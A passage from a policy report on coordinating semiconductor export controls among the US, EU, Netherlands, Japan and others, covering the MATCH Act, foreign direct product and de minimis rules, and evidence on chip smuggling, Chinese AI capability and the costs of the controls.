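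Finland's threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, according to an unofficial English text in Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024). South Korea's draft of July 2026 uses the same number. If Finland counts operations as the United States does, its threshold, like South Korea's, is 1,200 above the American threshold of 4,800.

The second update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. It again combined regime decisions with further commitments that member states had accepted. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a customs software company, says that the update expanded the list of integrated circuits in 3A501. It also added more chipmaking equipment, including machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium and machines that clean wafers one at a time. The Brussels Times, citing the Commission's announcement, reported that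 the new items include chips with one or more digital processing units.

That phrase also appears in the US entry for AI chips, so the drafters may have worked from the American text. But governments can use the same wording with different thresholds, and the threshold determines which chips need a licence. Both accounts of the update show that the EU controls more AI chips than it did a year earlier, but neither gives a threshold, so the EU's limits could match the American 4,800, the Finnish 6,000 or neither. A company with a chip rated between those figures has to check the entry in the Official Journal. Even identical thresholds would not cover the US tests of who owns the buyer and who rents the chips.

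Britain was due to follow on 1 December 2026. On 3 November, the government laid regulations before Parliament to update its controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The notice attributes these changes to Britain's "wider international commitments" and separates them from the changes Britain agreed through the regimes.

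### Designs for something more lasting

Governments can adopt parallel lists quickly, but no agreement obliges them to keep the lists aligned. Any of them can drop a control when its policy changes, and each new technology requires another round of talks. Officials and researchers have therefore considered more permanent arrangements.

| | Who takes part | Who decides | Can a member veto another's exports? |
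|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lists with License Exception IEC | Countries whose controls BIS accepts as equivalent | Each government for its own list; BIS for the exception | No |
| "Wassenaar minus one" | The 41 members other than Russia | Probably all of them, by consensus | No, if they keep the present rules |
| New regime of suppliers | Perhaps the G7, South Korea, the Netherlands and Australia | The founders would have to settle this | Only if they revive CoCom's rule |
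| Treaty | States that ratify it | Whatever the text provides | Only if the text allows it |
| Pax Silica | Signatories of the declaration | It sets up no procedure for adopting controls | No |

The United States and the EU discussed "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase covers two plans. One is to expel Russia, which the arrangement's rules make practically impossible. The other is for the remaining members to agree on control list entries without Russia and enact them at home, which requires nobody's permission. The second plan would keep the experts, the drafting rules and a membership that includes India and Türkiye, neither of which belongs to the groups that have usually led on chip controls.

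CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and result in a "minus several" instead of a "minus one". It found few precedents for excluding a state from a body of this kind, citing the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela in 2016. Excluding Russia would also remove only one veto, and many proposals had failed even before 2022.

A new regime could start with fewer members. CSIS reports suggestions for groups modelled on the G7 that would add important technology suppliers such as South Korea, the Netherlands and Australia. A dozen governments whose countries make most of the relevant goods can agree faster than the 42 in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and can share information they would not give to Russia. CSIS considers the Trade and Technology Council, the Quad and AUKUS too narrow. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the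 United States, has no large maker of advanced chips outside the United States.

Taiwan would be difficult to include in a supplier regime because many governments do not recognise it as a state and would hesitate to sign an agreement alongside it. A regime without Taiwan, however, would leave out most of the world's advanced chip production. Taiwan could adopt the group's control list without joining, as it does with Wassenaar's, but it would then have no part in writing the rules it applied.

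European objections are mostly about China. CSIS found European governments wary of a regime explicitly targeting China, because Beijing would see it as a provocation and could retaliate against their trade and investment. There was also concern that the controls might favour American companies. Adding members would slow talks, but it could reassure governments that the benefits did not all go to one country. Many governments have written the Wassenaar lists into their own law, so replacing the arrangement could leave those laws without a basis. A new group working alongside it would avoid this.

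The hardest choice for such a group is whether to bring back CoCom's veto. Parallel lists allow a member to approve a sale that the others had agreed to prevent, and a veto would stop this. American officials might expect to use it against sales of Dutch lithography machines, but the Netherlands and Japan could also use it against American sales. If the rule had existed in January 2026, either country could have objected when Washington began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. A US government that sees chip licences as its own to grant, and sometimes to bargain with, would be unlikely to accept that. A weaker rule, under which members promise to consult before approving a sale that another member had refused, might still help.

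A treaty could make such promises binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is already a source for the EU's control list, forbids its members to send the most dangerous chemicals to countries that have not joined. A treaty on chips could set a similar rule for agreed buyers or uses. The treaty would take years to negotiate and ratify, while the United States has rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since October 2022. The parties could put the thresholds in an annex that is easier to amend, but they would first have to agree on who may amend it, and the same question has deadlocked Wassenaar. CSIS reports that experts consider even a new institution impractical for most governments, and a treaty would require more from them.

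Countries outside any of these groups would also question it. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Governments of countries with weak oversight may see such a group as a club of rich countries that decides who can buy advanced technology. Some of these countries host the data centres and ports through which chips reach forbidden buyers, so their cooperation matters as much as that of some members. In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry proposed working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

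Pax Silica is the newest of these efforts and the one with a written declaration, which governments signed at a meeting held by the US State Department in Washington in December 2025. The declaration covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the group grew in June 2026. Membership is based on what countries contribute to the supply chain, so the group looks like the start of a supplier regime. The Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, attended the first meeting but did not sign at the time.

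The declaration is a political statement in which the signatories say they want to build trusted supply chains together and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It contains no control list and does not commit them to control any particular item, refuse any buyer or consult one another about licences. Japan's own control list and its licensing ministry still determine what a Japanese toolmaker may sell to a Chinese factory.

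## US rules that reach goods made in allied countries

When an ally leaves an item uncontrolled, the United States can apply its own export rules to goods made in that country. The de minimis rule extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to foreign-made goods containing more than a set share of controlled US content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A company that ignores either rule risks fines and being added to the Entity List, which could cut it off from American suppliers. Most companies therefore comply even if their own government would allow the sale.

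### A Dutch lithography machine under both rules

Suppose a Dutch company sells an immersion DUV machine to a chip factory in China for $60 million. The machine contains $18 million of American parts, including its light source. To apply the de minimis rule, the company picks out the parts that would need a US licence if someone shipped them to China on their own. Say these are worth $9 million. The company ignores the other American parts and works out the share:

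Controlled US share = controlled US parts ÷ price of the machine = $9 million ÷ $60 million = 15%

The threshold for China is usually 25%, so this rule does not cover the machine. The threshold for Iran or North Korea is 10%, so the machine would need a US licence to go there. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control another $7 million of the machine's parts, the share would rise to 27%, and the rule would cover sales of the same machine to China. BIS can also set the threshold at zero for particular goods, so that any controlled American part brings them under the rule.

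The foreign direct product rule takes no account of value. Since December 2024, the company has had to work through four questions for a machine like this one:

1. **Type.** Does the rule list this kind of chipmaking equipment? It lists the more precise immersion DUV machines.
2. **Manufacture.** Did the company make the machine with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them? A machine also counts if it contains a chip from such a plant. Nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, so nearly every machine with a chip inside meets this test.
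3. **Destination.** Does the company know that the machine is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo?
4. **Origin.** Is the country that the machine leaves from on the US list of exempt countries?

The Netherlands is on that list, so the company needs only a Dutch licence. A South Korean company selling the same machine from South Korea would need a licence from BIS.

BIS has had a foreign direct product rule since 1959 but rarely used it against whole industries until 2020, when it rewrote the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC complied, although Taiwan's government had imposed no such control.

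### Exemptions as an inducement

In October 2023 BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for some older immersion DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands had not listed them, so ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship them. When the Dutch government listed them in September 2024, ASML began applying to The Hague instead. The listing gave Washington a Dutch control on the machines and returned the decision over their export to the Dutch government.

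BIS applied the same bargain more widely on 2 December 2024. It issued one foreign direct product rule for advanced chipmaking equipment going anywhere in China, and another for a broader range of equipment going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. It also lowered the de minimis threshold to zero in the same cases. BIS exempted 33 countries from these requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, on the grounds that they had comparable controls. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exempt countries include Iceland, which suggests that BIS did not compare every country's chip equipment rules closely.

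License Exception IEC rewards an ally with easier access to American goods. The December 2024 exemption lets an ally license its own goods, which may matter more to a country with a large toolmaker. The exemption gives South Korea a reason to finish the equipment controls it drafted in July 2026, although the Korean government has other reasons to adopt them.

The United States weakened the exemption as an inducement by granting it to the Netherlands and Japan before they had matched American policy on services and named buyers. Once exempt, the two countries had little more to gain by matching that policy.

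### The Affiliates Rule

US controls can also reach a company in an allied country through its owners. Before September 2025, BIS generally treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate buyer, restricted only if BIS listed it too. The Affiliates Rule adds together the shares held by all listed owners and sets the threshold at 50%. If one listed Chinese company owned 30% of a German firm and another owned 25%, sales to the German firm would need the same licences as sales to its owners, even if neither controlled it. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply. An exporter that could not work out who owned a customer would have to apply for a licence.

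BIS's suspension of the rule runs to 10 January 2027. If BIS does not extend the suspension again, the rule will return without any new vote or consultation, and Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese owner, would again be exposed. The Dutch government had no say in the rule or its suspension, though it dealt with many of the consequences.

### What the MATCH Act would require

BIS has so far decided for itself how hard to press the allies, but the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set it a deadline. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), House members introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April.

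The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), contains two bans. The first requires officials to refuse licences for sending certain equipment anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It covers all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for those countries, and all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips. It exempts existing factories owned by companies from outside those countries, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

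Officials would also have to add any other tool or component that these countries cannot supply for themselves. Under the bill, they can supply a product only if their producers can meet 75% of the four countries' current demand, with a version that a leading chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy as the market leader's. But the test is based on production on the day the bill becomes law, so, read literally, it would keep a tool under control even after Chinese companies had caught up.

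The second ban covers almost anything going to particular Chinese facilities. These include every Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, and all facilities of five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers the companies' subsidiaries, joint ventures and research partners. A Dutch supplier could not sell an ordinary pump to a Chinese toolmaker if the pump contained any American content. This would close the gaps that Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, identified in the 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands.

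Both bans also cover servicing, which the bill defines as installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands would need a licence to help a SMIC technician fix a fault by video, and officials would have to refuse it.

The United States would start talks with the allies on the day the bill became law. After 150 days, the Commerce and State Departments would have to certify, for each country that makes covered equipment, either that it had adopted controls with the same practical effect or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country was taking steps they could verify. For each country that had not matched the controls, the Commerce Department would then have to:

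- apply the equipment ban to machines exported from that country;
- refuse licences for servicing at the covered Chinese factories;
- prohibit exports of anything with US content from that country to those factories.

The bill sets the de minimis threshold for US content at zero and presumes that any chip is a product of US technology. It would cover the Dutch machine with a 15% share of US content, even if the maker removed every American part but kept the chips.

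The bill also allows a less direct method: restricting the American components inside a machine. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and BIS could forbid the company to export them for use in machines bound for China, even if it doubted its authority over machines assembled in the Netherlands. An order covering exports from the United States is also harder to challenge in law than one covering exports from the Netherlands.

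Under the bill, an ally that later matched the controls could ask for relief, and the Commerce Department "may" lift the US rules but would not have to. If the ally then weakened its controls, the department would have to restore the US rules within 60 days of finding out.

The House committee worked from a gentler text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

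| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text is blunter in other respects. It would have the head of BIS write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers about their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them. It also lists removing allied countries' existing licence exemptions as one of the methods BIS could use. Those countries could therefore lose the 2024 exemption, which began as a reward for partial alignment.

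### Whether allies could comply in time

Allied law makes part of the bill's demand very hard to meet. The Netherlands could list more equipment and refuse every licence for China, but only EU sanctions could stop an unlisted part such as a pump from going to SMIC. The bill accepts other policies with "the same practical effect", though it is hard to think of one that would cover every ordinary part. The Dutch government also took more than twice the 150 days the Senate bill allows to follow the American controls of October 2022.

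Japan would have similar trouble. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets, and Tokyo Electron sells many of the deposition and etching tools the bill covers. Even the House text requires a presumption of denial, which Japan reportedly chose not to apply, so the trade ministry would have to change how it decides license applications as well as which items it controls. Japan would also need a way to restrict servicing that has no link to weapons of mass destruction. Its government has played a much smaller part than the Dutch government in the public debate over the bill, so it is unclear how far Japan would go to avoid US controls.

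### From stand-alone bill to defence bill

The sponsors tried to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July the act was in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, along with a ban on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and a requirement for companies to track their chips, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three measures.

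The politics changed in the autumn, after US officials accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The accusation had nothing to do with Dutch machines, but the three measures were moving through Congress together. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include them.

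On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. They quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official under President Biden, who said that negotiators had softened the act. It would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

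### The case for the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that current controls punish American companies without stopping China. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, told investors in October 2022 that the new US controls would reduce its revenue the following year by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Where a Japanese or Dutch company could lawfully sell a comparable tool, the American company lost the order and the Chinese factory could still get the equipment. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) presents the bill as a way to close these gaps.

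Supporters of the bill also point to the allies' delay. The United States had been asking the allies to match its policy since late 2022, and by spring 2026 they had matched most of the equipment list but little of the rest. Chinese factories used each delay to stockpile. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) supports the bill because it gives allies a fixed period to act and a known consequence if they don't. A deadline can also help an allied minister who favors the controls, because the minister can tell a company that it will lose the Chinese sale whether or not its own government acts.

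This reasoning is sound, but the House text gives allies reason to doubt that security is the only motive. It bars the Commerce Secretary from extending the deadline in any way that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied competitors. The Senate text states that an agreement reached with "positive incentives" would be the best outcome and calls for officials to assess some, but it offers none. An ally that gave up several billion dollars in sales would receive only the right to issue its own refusals.

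### The Dutch and European case against it

The Dutch government objects first to the bill's reach. In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), Stanciuc quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Other European companies would also suffer, including Germany's Zeiss, which supplies ASML's optics.

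ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. His company has the most to lose, and China has been trying to replace ASML for years anyway. But the bill would give Chinese factories a much stronger reason to accept worse domestic machines, particularly if nobody could repair their Dutch ones.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, defended the EU's existing controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026)). This does not answer the sponsors, who are complaining mainly about machines and servicing that the Netherlands lawfully allows. Even perfect enforcement of the Dutch controls would not resolve their complaint. His stronger point, in the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on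 ASML's China business* (2026), is that controls should be "agreed not imposed".

The allies can also object to what Washington lets its own companies sell. Since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, while the bill would have the Netherlands refuse to export machines that make less capable chips. A government might reasonably sell chips to keep China dependent but withhold lithography machines, because a chip does a fixed amount of work and becomes obsolete, while a machine can make chips for decades. That policy would still let an American company keep its Chinese customers while a Dutch one lost them. The defence bill answers only part of this complaint. It would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months, but Faisal notes that these are a generation ahead of the H200.

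In the last weeks of 2026, Dutch ministers tried to have the MATCH Act removed from the defence bill. Sjoerdsma called its removal the main priority and raised it at a meeting of EU trade ministers, while ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the government urge the European Commission to reject the act's extraterritorial parts, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). Sjoerdsma then planned an urgent trip to Washington in the week the text came out (The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026)).

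Sjoerdsma says he will ask the administration not to enforce the act if it passes anyway (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The administration might agree, since the White House opposed the bill in August, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business. But ASML could not rely on a promise not to enforce the act, because a later administration might prosecute sales made in the meantime.

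The EU could also retaliate through its own laws. A 1996 regulation, adopted to counter US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. If the EU added the MATCH Act to that list, ASML could not comply with both American and European law. The Dutch government has a strong reason to avoid putting the country's most valuable company in that position.

### When pressure has worked

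US pressure on allies worked quickly in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to goods for Russia and exempted countries that were adopting similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced its own controls within days and was exempted by early March. The Netherlands followed the same pattern more slowly, adding older DUV machines to its export control list in September 2024. Both countries could act under existing law, largely shared the American aim, and regained control over their own companies' exports.

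An earlier attempt to control goods made in allied countries failed in 1982. In June, President Reagan extended US controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. European governments wanted the gas and the equipment orders. France and Britain instructed companies to honour their contracts, the US government penalised some of those that did, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. The MATCH Act falls between these cases. The Dutch government accepts that China should not have the best machines, but disagrees with the US about older machines and servicing.

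Companies can respond to US controls by designing products without American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, sold satellites meant to contain no parts covered by US arms export rules, so that customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. It gave up the line in 2013 after the US government found that an American supplier had sold it controlled parts. The effort failed, but it lasted years and American suppliers lost business because of it.

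The threshold affects how tempting it is for toolmakers to replace American parts. Under a 25% rule, a toolmaker whose machine has 27% American content can escape US control by replacing one or two components. Gigaphoton of Japan, for instance, makes light sources that compete with the American ones ASML uses. Under the MATCH Act, replacing a few parts would not help, because a single chip made with American equipment would keep the machine under US control. No toolmaker could avoid that soon, but this might change over a decade, since each new model gives engineers a chance to choose a Japanese or European part, and a rule with no minimum share gives them a reason to avoid every American part.

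The loss of trust is harder to measure, but the Dutch record gives some idea. The Netherlands criticised US restrictions in 2023 but still went along with much of what Washington wanted. On 23 June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration on a visit to Washington, where he also lobbied against the bill, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated after the talks. Five months later he was seeking a common European response.

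The US could probably still force ASML to stop a shipment. It would have a much harder time forcing Dutch officials to share what they know about Chinese buyers, check what ASML's engineers do in Chinese factories, or add a new technology to their export control list before anyone has built it with American parts.

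## How to tell whether coordinated controls work

Supporters and critics of the MATCH Act disagree partly about facts: whether the existing controls have slowed China, who has borne their costs, and how much allied help matters. Each dispute needs its own evidence, because answering one does little to settle the others.

| Question | Useful evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the item stop flowing? | Indictments, customs records, grey-market prices | How much smuggling nobody detected |
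| Did China's capability suffer? | Chip output, tests of AI models, developers' accounts | What China would have built without the controls |
| Did the controlling countries lose more than they gained? | Sales, share prices, research spending | What the added security is worth |
| Did the allies change the result? | Toolmakers' sales to China by country | How much more allied companies would have sold if their governments had let them |

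### Whether the chips stopped flowing

Researchers usually estimate smuggling in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. An H200 also counts as one because it has the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power in the country.

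The researchers estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. On the supply side, they added up public allegations of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

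Epoch AI's detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also used Chinese government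 records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes.

Smuggling is only one of China's sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of them in spring 2026:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
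| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from what Chinese models need for training and use, and got nearly the same figure. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is within a factor of ten of the true figure. It raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of the Supermicro case alone.

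Rented chips are the largest and least certain source of China's computing power. Until November 2026, US rules mostly did not restrict renting, so the controls could have kept every chip out of China and still missed more than a third of its computing power. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls also provide no way to verify who uses a chip after it is sold, or for what purpose.

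### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output in total computing power will be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

High-bandwidth memory holds Huawei back most. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. These companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

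Huawei stockpiled processors too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company had more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC. Judging the controls by Huawei's 2025 output of about 800,000 chips therefore partly measures what Chinese companies had bought before the rules tightened or had obtained by evading them.

Prices give some idea of how scarce high-bandwidth memory has become in China. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) says that Huawei raised the price of its best chip by 20% to 50% in two months. That increase alone is weak evidence that the controls work, because the memory is scarce everywhere. But Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay, and the controls are the obvious reason.

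These forecasts could be wrong. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun small-scale production of a more advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's advantage in software and Huawei's skill at linking large numbers of weaker chips. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case for China, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. But it expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028.

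### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. Since 2023 they have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged another Chinese model, released in June, roughly equal to an American model from the previous December. By 3 December 2026 the gap had narrowed to 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

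The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident. Tests can also become too easy to separate models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of school competition maths problems, but they scored 41.7% and 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

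This makes headline comparisons hard to use. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. Neither result shows how the models compare on harder work. Public comparisons can also miss the best American systems. Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with selected companies when CAISI compared V4 Pro with publicly released models.

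### Why a narrow gap is ambiguous

Even a perfect measure of the gap between American and Chinese models would not show whether the controls work, because a developer that follows others needs less computing power. Suppose American developers have ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Those methods alone would let a Chinese developer match an American model about two years after its release, because 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10. The measured gaps are much shorter, so something else must also be helping Chinese developers.

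The gap between American and Chinese models may be narrow because China has more chips than estimated, which would count against the controls. Chinese developers may also have distilled American models or found more efficient methods of their own. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that by publishing their models and code, Chinese developers learn from one another and stay near the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. If distillation or efficiency explains the narrow gap, the chip controls may be working as intended while Chinese developers find ways around the shortage.

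A developer that relies on distillation should rarely take the lead, since it needs a better model to copy, and should fall further behind if it loses access to that model. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, which fits this prediction but would also fit if American developers simply had more money or experience. The coming year may provide a better test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation.

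A comparison of the best models also doesn't measure how many customers each country has the chips to serve, or how many research experiments it can run at once.

Chinese developers have said for years that they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

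Moonshot's account is the most specific. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as explaining a weak product or winning government support. But Moonshot's forecast is easy to check because its release dates are public.

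### What the controls cost

According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, people often argue about the cost of chip equipment controls without real-world data. The best broad study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), in which Crosignani and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined. They also cut ties with some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The economists found no sign that the suppliers made up for this by moving their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries.

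Toolmakers have fared better. The three leading American companies still sold China more than $20 billion of equipment in 2024, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost sales will leave American companies with less to spend on new technology, but the largest have so far increased their research spending. Between their 2022 and 2024 financial years, it rose from about $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion at Applied Materials and from $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion at Lam Research.

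The companies might have earned and spent still more without the controls, since Chinese factories were stockpiling and the AI boom was increasing orders elsewhere. The effect on research may also take years to appear, because companies plan new machines long before they sell them.

Some of the sales that American companies lost went to competitors in allied countries, so they were not a loss to the alliance as a whole. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, called US toolmakers the "biggest losers" of the chip dispute in Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies could not supply more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

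Researchers can't subtract these losses from the security gained, because nobody has put a credible price on delaying a Chinese weapons programme. A minister can still choose the cheaper of two controls that would cause similar delays.

### How much supply the allies remove

McGuire's sales figures let us estimate what allied participation adds to controls on equipment that processes silicon wafers. In 2024 the three American companies sold China about $20 billion, ASML $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron $5.5 billion, a total of $37 billion. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023. If their share was the same in 2024 and the five foreign companies supplied the rest, the market was worth $43 billion, of which Chinese companies supplied $6 billion.

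Share of supply removed = (blocked sales − replacement sales) ÷ total sales

If the United States alone blocked all its sales and nobody replaced them, China would lose 20 ÷ 43, or 47%, of its supply. If Japan and the Netherlands joined, China would lose 37 ÷ 43, or 86%. The second row of the table shows what happens if Dutch and Japanese companies increase their sales by half whenever their governments allow it. The third row shows what happens if Chinese companies also double theirs.

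| | United States alone | With Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
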